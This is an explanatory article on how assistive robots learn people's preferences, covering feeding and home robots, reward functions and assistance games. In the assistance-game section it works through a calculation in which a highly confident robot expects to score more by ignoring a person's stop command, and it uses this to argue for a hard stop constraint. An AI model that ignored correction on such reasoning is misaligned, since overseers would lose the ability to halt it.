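# How robots learn the preferences of the people they work with

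## What assistive robots do and how they decide

An assistive robot is designed to help a particular person with a task, physically or socially. Some robots feed or dress people who can't do it themselves. Others hand over tools and cups or tidy rooms, and some give only social help, such as reminding someone to take a pill. A welding arm in a car plant can treat every door alike, but a feeding robot has to adapt to each person. If it treats everyone the same way, it will eventually offer a spoonful to someone who is still chewing.

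A feeding robot, usually an arm on a table or a wheelchair, locates a piece of food with a camera, spears or scoops it, carries it to the mouth and holds still for the bite. Different foods need different movements, because a grape rolls away from a fork and soft tofu falls apart on it. The robot also has to decide when to approach and how close to stop, and diners have different preferences about both. Dressing involves longer contact with the body. Cloth hides the limb from the camera, the limb moves, and a sleeve that catches on an elbow can hurt, so the force at the gripper matters as much as the camera image.

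Handing someone an object takes a robot a second or two, and much of the difficulty is in timing the release. The object falls if the robot lets go too early, and the person has to tug if it lets go too late. Tidying a room involves hardly any contact with people but requires many small decisions, because the robot has to find a place for every object on the floor, and the right place depends on who lives there.

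A 2025 systematic review in *Geriatric Nursing*, summarised by Market Business News, covered 41 studies of robots that offer older people emotional support, help with communication, physical assistance or health management. The reviewers reported benefits for depression and quality of life, but also concerns about usability and safety. Because the studies cover very different machines, they do not show that the humanoid robots now on the market could safely dress or feed anyone.

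### A robot that passes pizza ingredients

An example from a kitchen helps explain how a robot of this kind chooses its next move. A woman is making a pizza at a counter, and a robot arm can reach six bowls of ingredients, which are tomato sauce, mozzarella, mushrooms, olives, ham and basil. The robot passes her the bowls, and she spreads the sauce and scatters the toppings.

The *state* is whatever affects the choice at one moment, such as what is already on the dough, where the bowls and her hands are, and what the gripper holds. The robot has to estimate the state from its cameras and joint sensors, and the estimate can be wrong if, say, her elbow hides the olives. Cameras cannot show some things that matter, such as her plan to leave the olives out.

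An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as grasp a bowl, move it towards her, let go of it, or wait. Waiting is often the best action. At a lower level, an action is a command to each motor.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the robot's action in each situation. Part of a policy might be "When the sauce is on and her hands are empty, bring the mozzarella." In current robots, the policy is usually a large neural network that nobody could write out as a list of such sentences. Figure, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots, describes a two-part design in *Helix*. A slow network interprets the scene and the high-level goal, and a fast one turns that interpretation into movements 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that Helix's successor extended this kind of control from the upper body to the whole robot, including walking and balance.

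That leaves the question of what makes one policy better than another. A *feature* is a measurable property of behaviour, such as speed, or distance from the face. A *reward function* is a rule that scores the robot's situations and actions, and which the robot tries to maximise. The simplest kind multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. For the pizza it might be

$$R(s,a) = 1000\,f_{\text{done}} - f_{\text{time}} - w\,f_{\text{crowd}}$$

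Here *s* is the state and *a* is the action. The first feature is 1 in the step that finishes the pizza and 0 in every other step. The second is the number of seconds the action takes. The third is 1 whenever the robot puts a bowl down next to one she has not used yet, and *w* is the penalty for crowding her. The robot looks for the policy with the highest total over the whole task.

Suppose a robot is helping a woman make pizza and has two plans (the numbers are invented). It can set out all six bowls at once, which gets the pizza ready in 180 seconds but crowds her five times. This plan scores 820 − 5*w*, where *w* is the penalty for crowding her once. Or it can bring each bowl when she has finished with the last, which takes 200 seconds, never crowds her, and scores 800.

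A robot with the fixed goal of finishing the pizza as soon as possible has *w* = 0, so it sets out everything at once, for a reward of 820 rather than 800. Its reward also doesn't depend on where her hands are, so if the shortest path for the mushrooms runs under her chin, the arm takes it. She might object to the reaching or to having no room left to work, or she might have wanted to fetch the cheese herself. These are preferences, meaning her ranking of the acceptable ways to reach the goal. The pizza can come out the same whether or not the robot respects them.

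Any *w* above 4 reverses the choice of plan, so the designer could fix this complaint by setting a larger value. But the next cook may like to have everything laid out before she starts, and the old value would be right for her.

Many home robots learn their policy by imitation, without a written reward function. People carry out the movements, and a network learns to reproduce them. Such a robot still trades speed against crowding, but how it does so depends on the habits of the people the designers recorded, who have probably never met the woman at the counter.

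In *open-loop* action, the robot chooses its whole sequence of actions before it starts and carries it out regardless of what the person does. For example, a robot helping someone cook would still bring the mushrooms after she had pushed the bowl away. In a *closed loop*, the person's responses change what the robot does next, which in turn affects how the person responds.

### What home robots can do in late 2026

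Robots that do housework have improved quickly from a low base. Most demonstrations still use robots that engineers have tuned to one task in one setting, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, advises against assuming that a skill transfers to other tasks or settings unless someone has shown that it does. It also estimates that typical robots are 3 to 10 times slower than people. This may hardly matter for tidying, which the robot can do while the resident is out. It matters more for feeding someone or passing a bowl, because the person is waiting.

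Memory is another weak point. Alper Canberk, who directs research at the home-robot company Sunday Robotics and has a product to promote, told WFTV that many current models work well over short stretches but lose track of chores that span several rooms. To take a plate from the dining table to the dishwasher, a robot has to remember where the dishwasher is when it cannot see it. Canberk's team gives its robot a 3D map of the home, after training on scans of more than 500 homes.

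Households can already order 1X's NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid robot that weighs about 30 kilograms. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) announced it in *NEO Home Robot* at $20,000, or $499 a month for later delivery. According to the announcement, NEO can open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights from the first day. For a chore it does not know, the owner books a "1X Expert", an employee who guides the robot remotely while it collects experience of the task. 1X's order page, *NEO*, lists this as a standard function alongside "basic autonomy".

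When the *Wall Street Journal* tried NEO at its launch in October 2025, a remote operator controlled every task (DroneXL, 2025). *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes an early press trial. Even with a person in a virtual-reality headset steering it, the robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher.

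The owner sets the time of each remote session and admits the operator by voice or phone. Rings of light on the robot's head change colour while a human is in control. The operator sees the home through the robot's cameras. 1X promises to blur people and lets owners mark rooms as off limits. SMARTmania points out that blurring a face does not hide letters on the table, and that a robot kept out of the bathroom cannot clean it.

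In April, 1X (2026) announced full-scale production of NEO at a factory in Hayward, California. The first robots were to go to the company's own laboratory and to internal home tests, with customer deliveries planned for later in the year. The company says it sold its first year's capacity, over 10,000 robots, within five days of the launch. These orders and delivery plans are evidence of demand, but only weak evidence of what NEO does in a kitchen without help.

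The other service that people can hire works in much the same way. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, sends humanoids to clean the homes of selected applicants for $30 an hour. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reports that Tau usually sends two robots per visit, and that in December a person was still operating each of them from a central location with some help from AI. Tau's chief executive thinks present technology cannot yet run a humanoid entirely without human intervention, according to *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* in the Greek edition of HuffPost. One customer thought the robot did fairly well at spraying and wiping a surface and less well on the bathtub, according to *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»* on the Greek news site Newsit.

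When NEO is in an expert session, or when Tau's robots are working, a remote human operator makes many of the decisions. Even an operator who has never seen the kitchen knows that people dislike having a wet cloth dragged over their mail. A good result under remote control is therefore weak evidence of what the robot would have chosen on its own.

### Figure's tests in 30 unfamiliar homes

The most informative recent test of robots working on their own comes from Figure, which published results for Helix 2.5, the newest version of its network, on 17 September 2026. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had the robot work in them "without any new training". The three tasks were tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed.

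The phrase needs some care. The robot had practised all three tasks, but elsewhere. What was new to it were the homes and the objects. The news site Infobae sets out the rules in Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). Figure set aside toys, towels and bedding that did not appear in the task training data, and used the sofas and beds that it found in each home. It kept one fixed version of the network per task across all 30 homes, and it wrote the grading rules before the trials began:

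| Task | What counted as success | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying the living room | All of 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | One minute per toy |
| Folding towels | Four corners within about an inch of each other | Three minutes per towel |
| Making the bed | Pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, fabric smooth | One minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

Attempts received no partial credit, and an attempt counted as a failure if a human stepped in for safety. Under these rules, the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to the Kommersant columnist Леви in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*.

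For comparison, Figure trained a second network with the same design and task data but skipped pretraining, an earlier round of learning from Index, the company's collection of videos of everyday human activity, which participants record with a phone app or wearable cameras. This network's success rate was 9% (Levi has 8.3%). Because the two networks differed only in pretraining and the evaluation was blind, this is decent evidence that learning from videos of people helps a robot work in an unfamiliar house. The gap is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

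It is still one company's test of its own product. Gulf News notes that no independent reviewers have checked the figures, and Figure itself cautions that it has not solved general humanoid robotics. The 56% is also hard to interpret. Because one mishandled toy fails the whole trial, a robot that handled each toy correctly 96% of the time, independently of the others, would clear a room of 15 toys only about 54% of the time. A failed trial may also mean either that one toy was left under the sofa or that a person lunged to stop the robot, and the difference would matter to a household.

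Helix 2.5 responds to what happens around it. When a grasp or a fold goes wrong, the robot may step back, shift its stance or walk round to the far side of the bed and carry on, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. But it is responding to the duvet, not to a resident. The grading rules don't score how a resident responded, and Figure had put the toys on the floor.

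The 56% success rate therefore measures how often the robot finished the task, not whether it did the task as the person living there would have wanted. The grading rules even build in one preference by requiring a duvet pulled up smooth to the top third of the bed. Some people like a bed made that way, but others fold the duvet at the foot or leave it thrown back to air. They might remake a bed that had met every criterion, so raising the success rate to 100% would not help them.

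## What a preference is and how it differs from a goal

A request usually specifies what someone wants done but leaves open most of how to do it. A robot asked to "prepare an apple" still has to decide whether to wash it, whether to cut it and where to put it. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2026) points out that people differ in these choices and seldom state them. The *goal* is the state of the world that the task should bring about, in this case an apple ready to eat. A *preference* is a person's ranking of the acceptable ways to reach the goal, including who does which part.

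A ranking implies that the person can accept her second choice. Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, use this to distinguish preferences from goals. In their planning software, the goal is a hard constraint, which every plan must meet. Preferences are soft constraints, which the person would like the plan to meet but will give up if meeting them takes too much effort or conflicts with something else. For a robot that helps a cook, passing the ingredients in the recipe is a hard constraint, while a preference about how often it opens the kitchen cabinets is a soft one.

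Ways of doing the task that would injure the person, or that she would refuse outright, fall outside the ranking altogether.

### Telling preferences apart at the lunch table

Suppose a woman who cannot use her arms eats lunch with the help of a feeding robot. Several facts about her affect what the robot should do, but only one of those below is a preference.

| Kind | Example | How it differs from a preference |
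|---|---|---|
| Goal | She has eaten her lunch | It is the same however the robot feeds her |
| Preference | She likes the fork to come from the side | |
| Momentary intention | She wants potato for the next bite | It is over once she has eaten the potato |
| Safety constraint | The fork must stop when she coughs | No gain in speed or comfort justifies breaking it |
| Habit | She eats her vegetables first, as she did as a child | She may do it without liking it better |
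| Physical need | She cannot turn her head to the left | It holds whether she likes it or not |
| Moral value | She eats no meat because she thinks killing animals is wrong | She would not give it up for convenience |

Researchers often use "intention" and "preference" interchangeably, but *Learning Human Preferences for Physical Human-Robot Cooperation* (van der Spaa, 2024), a Delft dissertation, separates them. An intention is what someone is trying to do, and a preference is how they like to do it. The distinction depends on the size of the task. When two partners restack boxes, the final stack is the intention and the order of the moves is a preference, but each move also has its own intention. Intentions and preferences also differ in how long the information stays valid. If a robot serving lunch stores one request for potato as a lasting preference, it will keep serving potato even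 when the person wants something else. Intentions can also change halfway through a task, a problem that *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) addresses.

Asking people what they prefer is more reliable than inferring it from their habits or from what is healthy for them. Van der Spaa first built a planner that chose how a person and a robot should turn a large box to keep the person's posture healthy. Her tests strengthened a suspicion that ergonomics could not explain what many people prefer. People don't necessarily prefer what is good for them, she writes, and habits can be strong. But a habit is evidence of a preference, not proof of one. The woman at lunch may eat fast because the staff at her last care home were always in a hurry, and the way to find out is to offer her a slower meal.

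If a woman refuses meat on moral grounds and eats lentils instead, a robot that only watched her plate could not tell whether she objects to meat or merely likes lentils better. When the kitchen runs out of lentils, someone who merely likes them better will eat ham, but she will still refuse it. The robot should treat her refusal like a safety constraint, except that she set it herself.

### The goal-plus-preference formula

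The reward function for the pizza robot put finishing, speed and crowding into one sum. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, who also study a robot that passes pizza ingredients, split the reward into two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{goal}} + \gamma R_{\text{pref}}, \qquad R_{\text{pref}} = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots + w_k\phi_k$$

*R* is the total score for one step, given the state, the robot's action and the person's action. *R*<sub>goal</sub> scores progress on the task. In their pizza task it is highest when a topping that belongs on the pizza moves from storage to the workstation or onto the dough. Each φ (phi) is a feature, such as whether the cheese went on before the sauce, and *k* is the number of features. Each *w* is the weight of that feature for this person, which is positive if she likes it, negative if she dislikes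 it and zero if she doesn't care. The factor γ (gamma) sets how much her preferences count relative to the goal. Candon and colleagues call it domain-specific, so it belongs to the kind of task and not to the person. (Elsewhere in robotics the same letter often stands for a discount on future rewards.)

They separate the goal from the preferences because doing nothing towards the goal can be worse than violating a preference, and because the goal may be public when the preferences are not. Their robot therefore starts with *R*<sub>goal</sub> and the features and has to estimate only the weights, using methods that a later section explains.

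In the earlier pizza example, let finishing and speed make up *R*<sub>goal</sub>, and let crowding be the only preference feature, with a weight of −1. Then γ replaces the penalty *w*, and the robot again stops crowding her only when γ is above 4. When γ is small, preferences affect the choice only between plans that serve the goal almost equally well, and when γ = 0 they have no effect.

A very large γ causes a different problem. Suppose the counter is so small that both plans crowd her five times. The better plan scores 820 − 5γ, while giving up at once scores 0, so with γ above 164 the robot does best by not helping with the pizza. Candon and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the preferences do not conflict with the goal. That assumption is reasonable for the order of toppings but less so for feeding, where a diner who likes the fork far from her face would go hungry if the robot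 followed her preference fully.

Only the product of γ and the weights affects behaviour, since doubling every weight and halving γ changes nothing. A value of γ therefore means little until the designer fixes the scale of the weights. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also scores behaviour by a weighted sum of features, and it fixes the scale by limiting the length of the weight vector to 1.

### Movement, order and who does what

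Preferences about movement concern speed, distance and path. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) records what participants wanted in their own words. Six said roughly that a robot should carry sharper utensils further from the person. Others were more specific, such as one who wanted the knife very far away but would accept a fork at half an arm's length. Seven wanted the robot's hand to stay further from the stove when it was hotter, and one agreed "except when there's a spatula in hand". A reward that only adds separate terms for stove distance and holding a spatula can't express that exception, so the designer has to add a feature for the combination.

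Preferences about the order of work can change the sequence without changing the individual movements. Candon and colleagues include six such preferences, such as cheese before sauce, and two features for how many ingredients may be in the shared workspace at once, for a total of eight weights. In Narcomey and colleagues' kitchen, a user may want snacks on the table before the dishes.

People also care about who does which part. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), participants in one condition could divide the work by voice, with requests such as "Finish the left figure, I'll do the right one". All but two preferred this to an automatic split, citing a greater sense of control and a more predictable robot. The automatic split gave the person and the robot seven activities each. When people could choose, they did 8.7 on average,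 so at least in this task they were not trying to do less work. No two of them divided the work in the same way. A player in *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), where the partners were software agents in a game, similarly praised an agent that moved aside when the player chose its target.

*Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2023) turns this into a learning problem. Its example is a person and a robot unloading a dishwasher. The person does not trust the robot with glasses and china but is happy for it to take the cutlery. Plates are the safest items for the robot to handle, because they stand upright in the rack. In a good division, the robot takes the plates and cutlery, and the person takes the glasses and the rest of the china.

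The reward is the sum of three parts: one for the shared task, one for the jobs the person likes to do, and one for the jobs that suit the robot. The robot knows every part except the person's, so it starts with a list of preferences she might have. Each time she picks an object, the robot raises the probability of the preferences that would make that object a good choice, assuming she expects the robot to respond as well as possible. It then chooses the job for itself that has the highest expected total reward.

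A second version of the robot gets a bonus for leaving the person an informative choice. Suppose three bowls and a cup are waiting. If the robot takes the cup, she has to take a bowl, and the robot learns nothing about her. If it takes a bowl, she can choose between a bowl and the cup. In Zhao and colleagues' worked example, leaving her that choice raises the team's score by three points, because the cup is worth more to her than to the robot.

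In the simulations, a robot and a simulated person cleared away three objects, two of which were too heavy for one of them to move alone. They did this six times in a row, with 100 random sets of rewards. Both versions did well when the simulated person behaved as the robot assumed, and also when the person behaved in a way that none of the competing robots assumed. When the simulated person acted to teach the robot, a rival method that assumes such teaching did better. The bonus for informative choices made no significant difference overall.

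Five people then tried an on-screen version of the task, playing three rounds with each of four robots. In the last round, teams earned 86% of the best possible reward with the bonus, 72% without it, 62% with a robot that learned a single joint reward, and 48% with the one that expected teaching. Zhao and colleagues ran no statistical tests because the group was so small, and I would not read much into the order.

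Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge a problem with the model itself: the person's part of the reward depends only on her own actions. The woman at the dishwasher takes the glasses because she doesn't want the robot to touch them, but the formula can represent only that she likes unloading glasses. If she left the kitchen for a minute, the robot would still score points for starting on them. Candon and colleagues fix this with features that cover both partners' actions, but they assign the roles in advance (the robot passes, the person assembles), so their robot never has to learn who should do what.

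### Do people notice when a robot follows their preferences?

*Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?* (Canal, Torras and Alenyà, 2021) tested this with 30 healthy volunteers aged 20 to 39. Most were used to technology, and 86% were men. Robot arms simulated feeding them one spoonful with an empty spoon, put a shoe on them and helped them into a wide shirt used in place of a jacket.

Before each task, the participants chose how fast the robot should move and how often it should speak, and they answered one question specific to the task. For feeding, they said how close the robot should come, which helped determine whether it put the spoon into their mouth or held it still for them to take the food. For the shoe and the jacket, they said how far they could move their right foot or arm, and they were allowed to pretend to have an injury. The study calls all of these answers preferences,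 but the answers about the foot and arm describe physical needs.

Every participant did each of three tasks twice. In two of the tasks, one run followed the participant's choices and the other used deliberately different settings. In the other task, a control, both runs used the same settings, which did not follow the participant's choices. Participants knew that their preferences might appear in the first run, the second or neither, and afterwards they guessed which.

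Participants were right 72% of the time (80% for the shoe, 70% for the jacket and 67% for feeding). Guessing would have been right about a third of the time, so most people could recognise their own settings without having seen the task before. They had the most trouble with the control, because some picked a run even when they were visibly unsure. Feeding may have been the hardest task because the researchers limited its speeds to a narrower range for safety, which made the two runs more alike.

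It is less clear whether the robot's compliance made the assistance better. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the interaction was more pleasant when the robot used their preferences. The average was 4.02 when one of the runs had used them and 3.27 in the control. The difference was significant overall and for the shoe and jacket tasks, but Canal and colleagues report no significant result for feeding alone.

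I think this comparison is weaker than it looks. No run in the control used the preferences, so the statement didn't refer to anything, and people tended to give it a low or middling score. The ratings suggest that participants preferred the matching run, but they don't show by how much. The matching run was also compared with a robot whose settings contradicted the participant's choices, and a robot with sensible defaults might have done nearly as well as the matching one.

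Most participants agreed that taking preferences into account would improve the help that dependent people get, but the participants were able-bodied adults who did not need help eating. The study did not measure whether anyone ate or dressed more easily.

### Hard cases for the definition

Canal and colleagues' participants had to choose a speed before they had seen the robot move, so someone who ticked "quick" was guessing what she would like. Newman (2024), in a thesis on assistive robots, allows for preferences that arise from carrying out the collaboration itself, and van der Spaa notes that people find it easier to try out or demonstrate what they like than to describe it. The definition can accommodate this if a ranking may have gaps that experience fills. The mathematics has more trouble. Zhao and colleagues assume that the person knows her own reward completely from the start, whereas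 a diner on her first day with a feeding robot has no settled weight for fork distance. The robot should treat her first answer as provisional and let her try something else. (What she tries can itself shape what she comes to like, a difficulty for a later section.)

Suppose a diner wants the robot to bring the spoon faster than is safe. If the designer makes safety one more feature in the sum, a strong enough preference for speed will outweigh it. A speed limit avoids this because it removes the dangerous plans before the robot compares any scores. Her preference still counts, but only among the speeds that remain, as in Canal and colleagues' feeding task. Preference and safety often agree, as with the people who wanted sharp utensils kept away from them, but the limit also has to hold for someone who doesn't mind the knife. It is harder to say how much risk she may accept for herself. If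 she would rather stain her blouse than wear a bib, that is clearly a preference, and the robot should leave off the bib.

Fatigue can make a preference seem to reverse. At the start of lunch, a woman being fed by a robot likes to lean forward and take the food from a spoon that the robot holds still. Twenty bites later, she wants the robot to put the food in her mouth. Her behaviour looks inconsistent if preferences stay fixed over time, as Narcomey and colleagues assume for their method, but her ranking may have depended on tiredness all along. Suppose the feature "she takes the food herself" has a weight of 2, and the same feature multiplied by her tiredness, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a weight of −3. Leaning forward then scores 2 when she is fresh and −1 when she is exhausted, and her preference switches at a tiredness of two thirds. A robot that can measure tiredness could anticipate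 the change, while one that can't will have to learn it again at every meal. If she becomes too weak to lean forward at all, having the robot put the food in her mouth is a physical need rather than a preference.

A caregiver may also disagree with the person she looks after. Suppose a daughter tells the robot to speed up, but her mother likes long pauses between bites. The preference about how the mother eats is the mother's, because the definition ranks ways of helping by what the person being helped would choose. How the robot should treat the daughter's request depends on her reason for it. If she has to leave at one o'clock, she has a preference of her own, and weighing it against her mother's is a problem of serving several people at once. If she says that her mother chokes when meals drag on, she is making a claim about safety, which is true or false regardless of what either of them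 wants. If the mother can no longer speak, the daughter's account of how she used to eat may be the best evidence of what the mother wants.

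## Why a robot should learn from the person instead of pursuing a fixed goal

A robot with a fixed goal works well for people who happen to like what its designer assumed. The case for having it learn from each person rests on four claims:

1. People differ in ways that matter to them.
2. Designers cannot list the differences in advance.
3. What people do and say carries information about what they prefer.
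4. Acting on a wrong guess costs more than finding out.

Each of these is false for some tasks, and for those tasks a simpler robot may be the better choice.

### Would a default or a settings menu do?

There is decent evidence that people differ. In Canal and colleagues' study, participants could usually tell which run had followed their settings, and no two people in the role-allocation experiment divided the work in the same way. But people may notice a difference without minding it, so perhaps a slow, quiet robot that keeps its distance would suit nearly everyone.

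For some tasks, most people want the same thing, and a default is a good first guess as long as the robot can move away from it. If 95% of diners want the fork to come from the side, a feeding robot should start there with a new diner. But if it could never change its approach, the other 5% would get the wrong one at every bite.

A settings menu would let the owner tell the robot her preferences without any machine learning. It is cheap to build, and she can see exactly what she has chosen. For a few lasting choices, such as the volume of the robot's voice or which rooms it may enter, a menu is probably better than having the robot infer what she wants.

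Menus work less well when preferences depend on the situation. A menu can include an exception, like the one for spatulas near a hot stove, only if the designer thought of it. Even ten yes-or-no settings need 100 switches if each setting can differ across ten circumstances.

People also misstate what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Designers make the same kind of mistake. In a textbook example the paper cites, a vacuum robot gets a reward each time it cleans up dirt, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

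A robot that learns from the person can still use a menu, treating the ticked boxes as its first evidence of what they want. If a diner keeps leaning away from a fork that she set to "near", the robot can revise the setting or ask her about it.

### What choices reveal

A woman unloading the dishwasher with a robot takes the glasses first. She may not trust the robot with glass, the glasses may be nearest, or she may always start with them. However long an observer watches, it cannot tell which explanation is right without assuming something about how people choose, because any action could come from what she wants or from a habit she would follow whatever she wanted.

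Most methods therefore assume that people choose better options more often, but not always (the next section gives the formula). The robot can then narrow down the explanations by observing her choices in different circumstances. If she still takes the glasses when the plates are nearer, nearness is not the reason. The robot only has to tell apart preferences that call for different actions. Here, it can start on the plates whichever of the three explanations is right.

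The assumption about how people choose is never exactly true, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that even slightly wrong reward functions can make an assistant directly harmful. It proposes that the assistant increase the person's empowerment instead of inferring a reward. Empowerment is roughly how much her actions can affect what happens next. A robot could increase it by clearing a path to the counter, without knowing what she plans to cook. But many preferences are between options that leave her equally free. Empowerment gives a feeding robot no reason to bring the fork from the left rather than the right, even if she can't stand one of them.

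### When is a question worth asking?

A wrong guess is sometimes less disruptive than a question. In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, Fern and Tadepalli study problems in which the person accepts a helpful action and can easily ignore an unhelpful one. A robot that slides the wrong bowl of toppings to the cook nearly fits this description. She loses a second pushing the bowl aside, while a question might have interrupted her for longer. However, a diner who cannot use her arms can't ignore a robot's fork as easily.

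A small calculation shows what the choice depends on. The robot has two options, and the person wants exactly one of them. The right one scores +1 and the wrong one −1. Asking costs *c*, and for now she always answers correctly. If the robot has probability *p* that its preferred option is the right one, then

$$\text{value of acting} = p - (1-p) = 2p - 1, \qquad \text{value of asking} = 1 - c$$

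Suppose a robot's guess about what the person wants is right with probability *p*. Acting on a right guess is worth 1, and acting on a wrong one is worth −1. Asking first ensures the right action but reduces its value by *c*. The robot should therefore ask when *c* is below 2(1 − *p*). At 60% confidence, acting without asking is worth 0.2 on average, so the robot should ask if *c* is below 0.8. At 95%, acting is worth 0.9, so it should ask only if *c* is below 0.1. A robot with a fixed goal behaves as if *p* were 1, so it won't ask if *c* is above 0.

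The result changes a good deal with the assumptions. The table gives the highest cost at which asking still pays, if the robot may also do nothing for a score of 0:

| Assumption | At 60% confidence | At 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A wrong action scores −10 | 1 | 0.55 |
| The answer holds for the next 20 bites | 16 | 2 |
| Her answer is wrong one time in ten | 0.6 | Asking never pays |

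The figures for 20 bites assume that the robot would otherwise learn nothing from her reactions. They show why a question about a lasting preference is more useful at the start of a meal than near the end. In the bottom row, the robot is 95% confident before asking, and she answers wrongly one time in ten. If she says "no", the robot is still 68% confident in its original choice, so the question bothers her without changing what the robot does.

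All of this presumes that a robot with 60% confidence is right about six times in ten, which a later section takes up.

### Assistance games

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) presents an early mathematical model of this situation. The assistant can see what a person does but not her goal, and it picks actions to help her reach that goal. Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best action is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a predictable result, so no known method can solve all large cases in reasonable time. Their model treats the person as part of the environment, which the assistant works around as she pursues her goal.

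Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made her a second player. Their model, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and others call an *assistance game*, has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how the actions change the state, and one reward function:

$$R(s, a^{H}, a^{R}; \theta)$$

Here *s* is the state, *a<sup>H</sup>* is the person's action and *a<sup>R</sup>* is the robot's. What she wants is represented by θ (theta), which for the pizza robot could be the list of weights on her preferences. Both players receive the same reward at every step, but only she knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches her.

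A robot can share a person's reward without copying her desires. If her behaviour in the morning suggests that she wants coffee, the robot should make coffee for her rather than want coffee itself.

The robot doesn't need separate rules to make it watch the person or ask her questions. Her actions depend on θ, so watching them helps the robot earn more reward, and asking a question is worthwhile whenever the calculation above favours it.

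The same reasoning leads a robot to accept correction. Suppose the robot is 60% confident that its action is the one the person wants, and that a right action scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. If the robot ignores her, its expected score is 0.2. If it lets her stop it, and she does so exactly when it is wrong, the wrong action scores 0 instead of −1 and the expected score rises to 0.6. A robot that is certain of its goal expects to score 1 either way, so it expects to gain nothing by listening.

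This argument weakens as the robot grows more confident. When the robot is 95% sure its action is right, letting her stop it is worth 0.95 and ignoring her is worth 0.90. If she mistakenly stops more than about one right action in 19, the robot expects to score higher by ignoring her. Its confidence may be misplaced, so the designer should make the stop command a hard constraint instead of relying on the robot's uncertainty to make it obey.

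The person also has a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that assumes she is making whatever she values most would conclude that she much prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, her own items are worth 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1.

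Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. The robot learned better from demonstrations chosen to teach than from demonstrations chosen to earn the most reward. However, the simulated teacher knew how the robot learned, which a new owner would not know.

### Why not learn the reward first?

A simpler plan is to separate learning from helping. The owner spends an afternoon giving demonstrations, and the robot fits a reward function to them and then maximises that function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as an assistance game with a learning phase and a deployment phase. In the deployment phase the robot gets no new information about her, so the best it can do is act on the average θ among those it still considers possible. If it can't tell whether she loves olives or hates them equally strongly, it permanently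 gives olives a weight of zero.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) compares assistance with reward learning. According to the summary in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), an assistant that plays the joint game can satisfy people's preferences better than one that uses traditional reward learning.

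Suppose a cook is making pizza with a robot's help, and she leaves the room before the robot knows whether she wants olives. A robot that has to finish learning before it helps would either wait for her or guess. One that can learn while it helps can fetch the sauce and mozzarella, which every version of the pizza needs, and ask about the olives when she comes back. It also never has to ask whether she wants ham if the ham has run out.

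A related problem is that designers often collect rewards and demonstrations before training begins, when the person is least sure what information would help (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, 2020).

If a robot learns a reward function first and then keeps it fixed, engineers can test that function before the robot goes near anyone, whereas a robot that keeps learning may behave differently a month after it passed its tests. Computing a policy for a known reward is also far easier than planning under uncertainty about it.

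### The limits of watching

A robot may not learn the right goal just by watching a person for longer. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) prove in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that watching can leave the robot stuck on the wrong goal when it has to act, no matter how rationally the person behaves. In *One Step to Alignment*, Lazarski (2026) attributes this limit to the assumption in classical methods that the person acts as if she were alone and the robot only observes.

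In one example, a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. She places the third block, and the robot places the fourth.

Suppose the robot starts with a 25% belief that the person wants the wide shape. If she were building alone, she would always place the third block at the side for the wide shape, but only half the time for the tall shape, which allows either position. A block at the side is therefore twice as likely if she wants the wide shape, which raises the robot's belief to only 40%. The robot still favours the tall shape and puts the last block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts the last one at the side, so she gets the tall shape either way.

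In general, if *b* is the robot's initial belief in the wide shape, its belief after a block at the side is at most

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This is below one half whenever *b* is below one third, and then nothing she can do will get her the wide shape.

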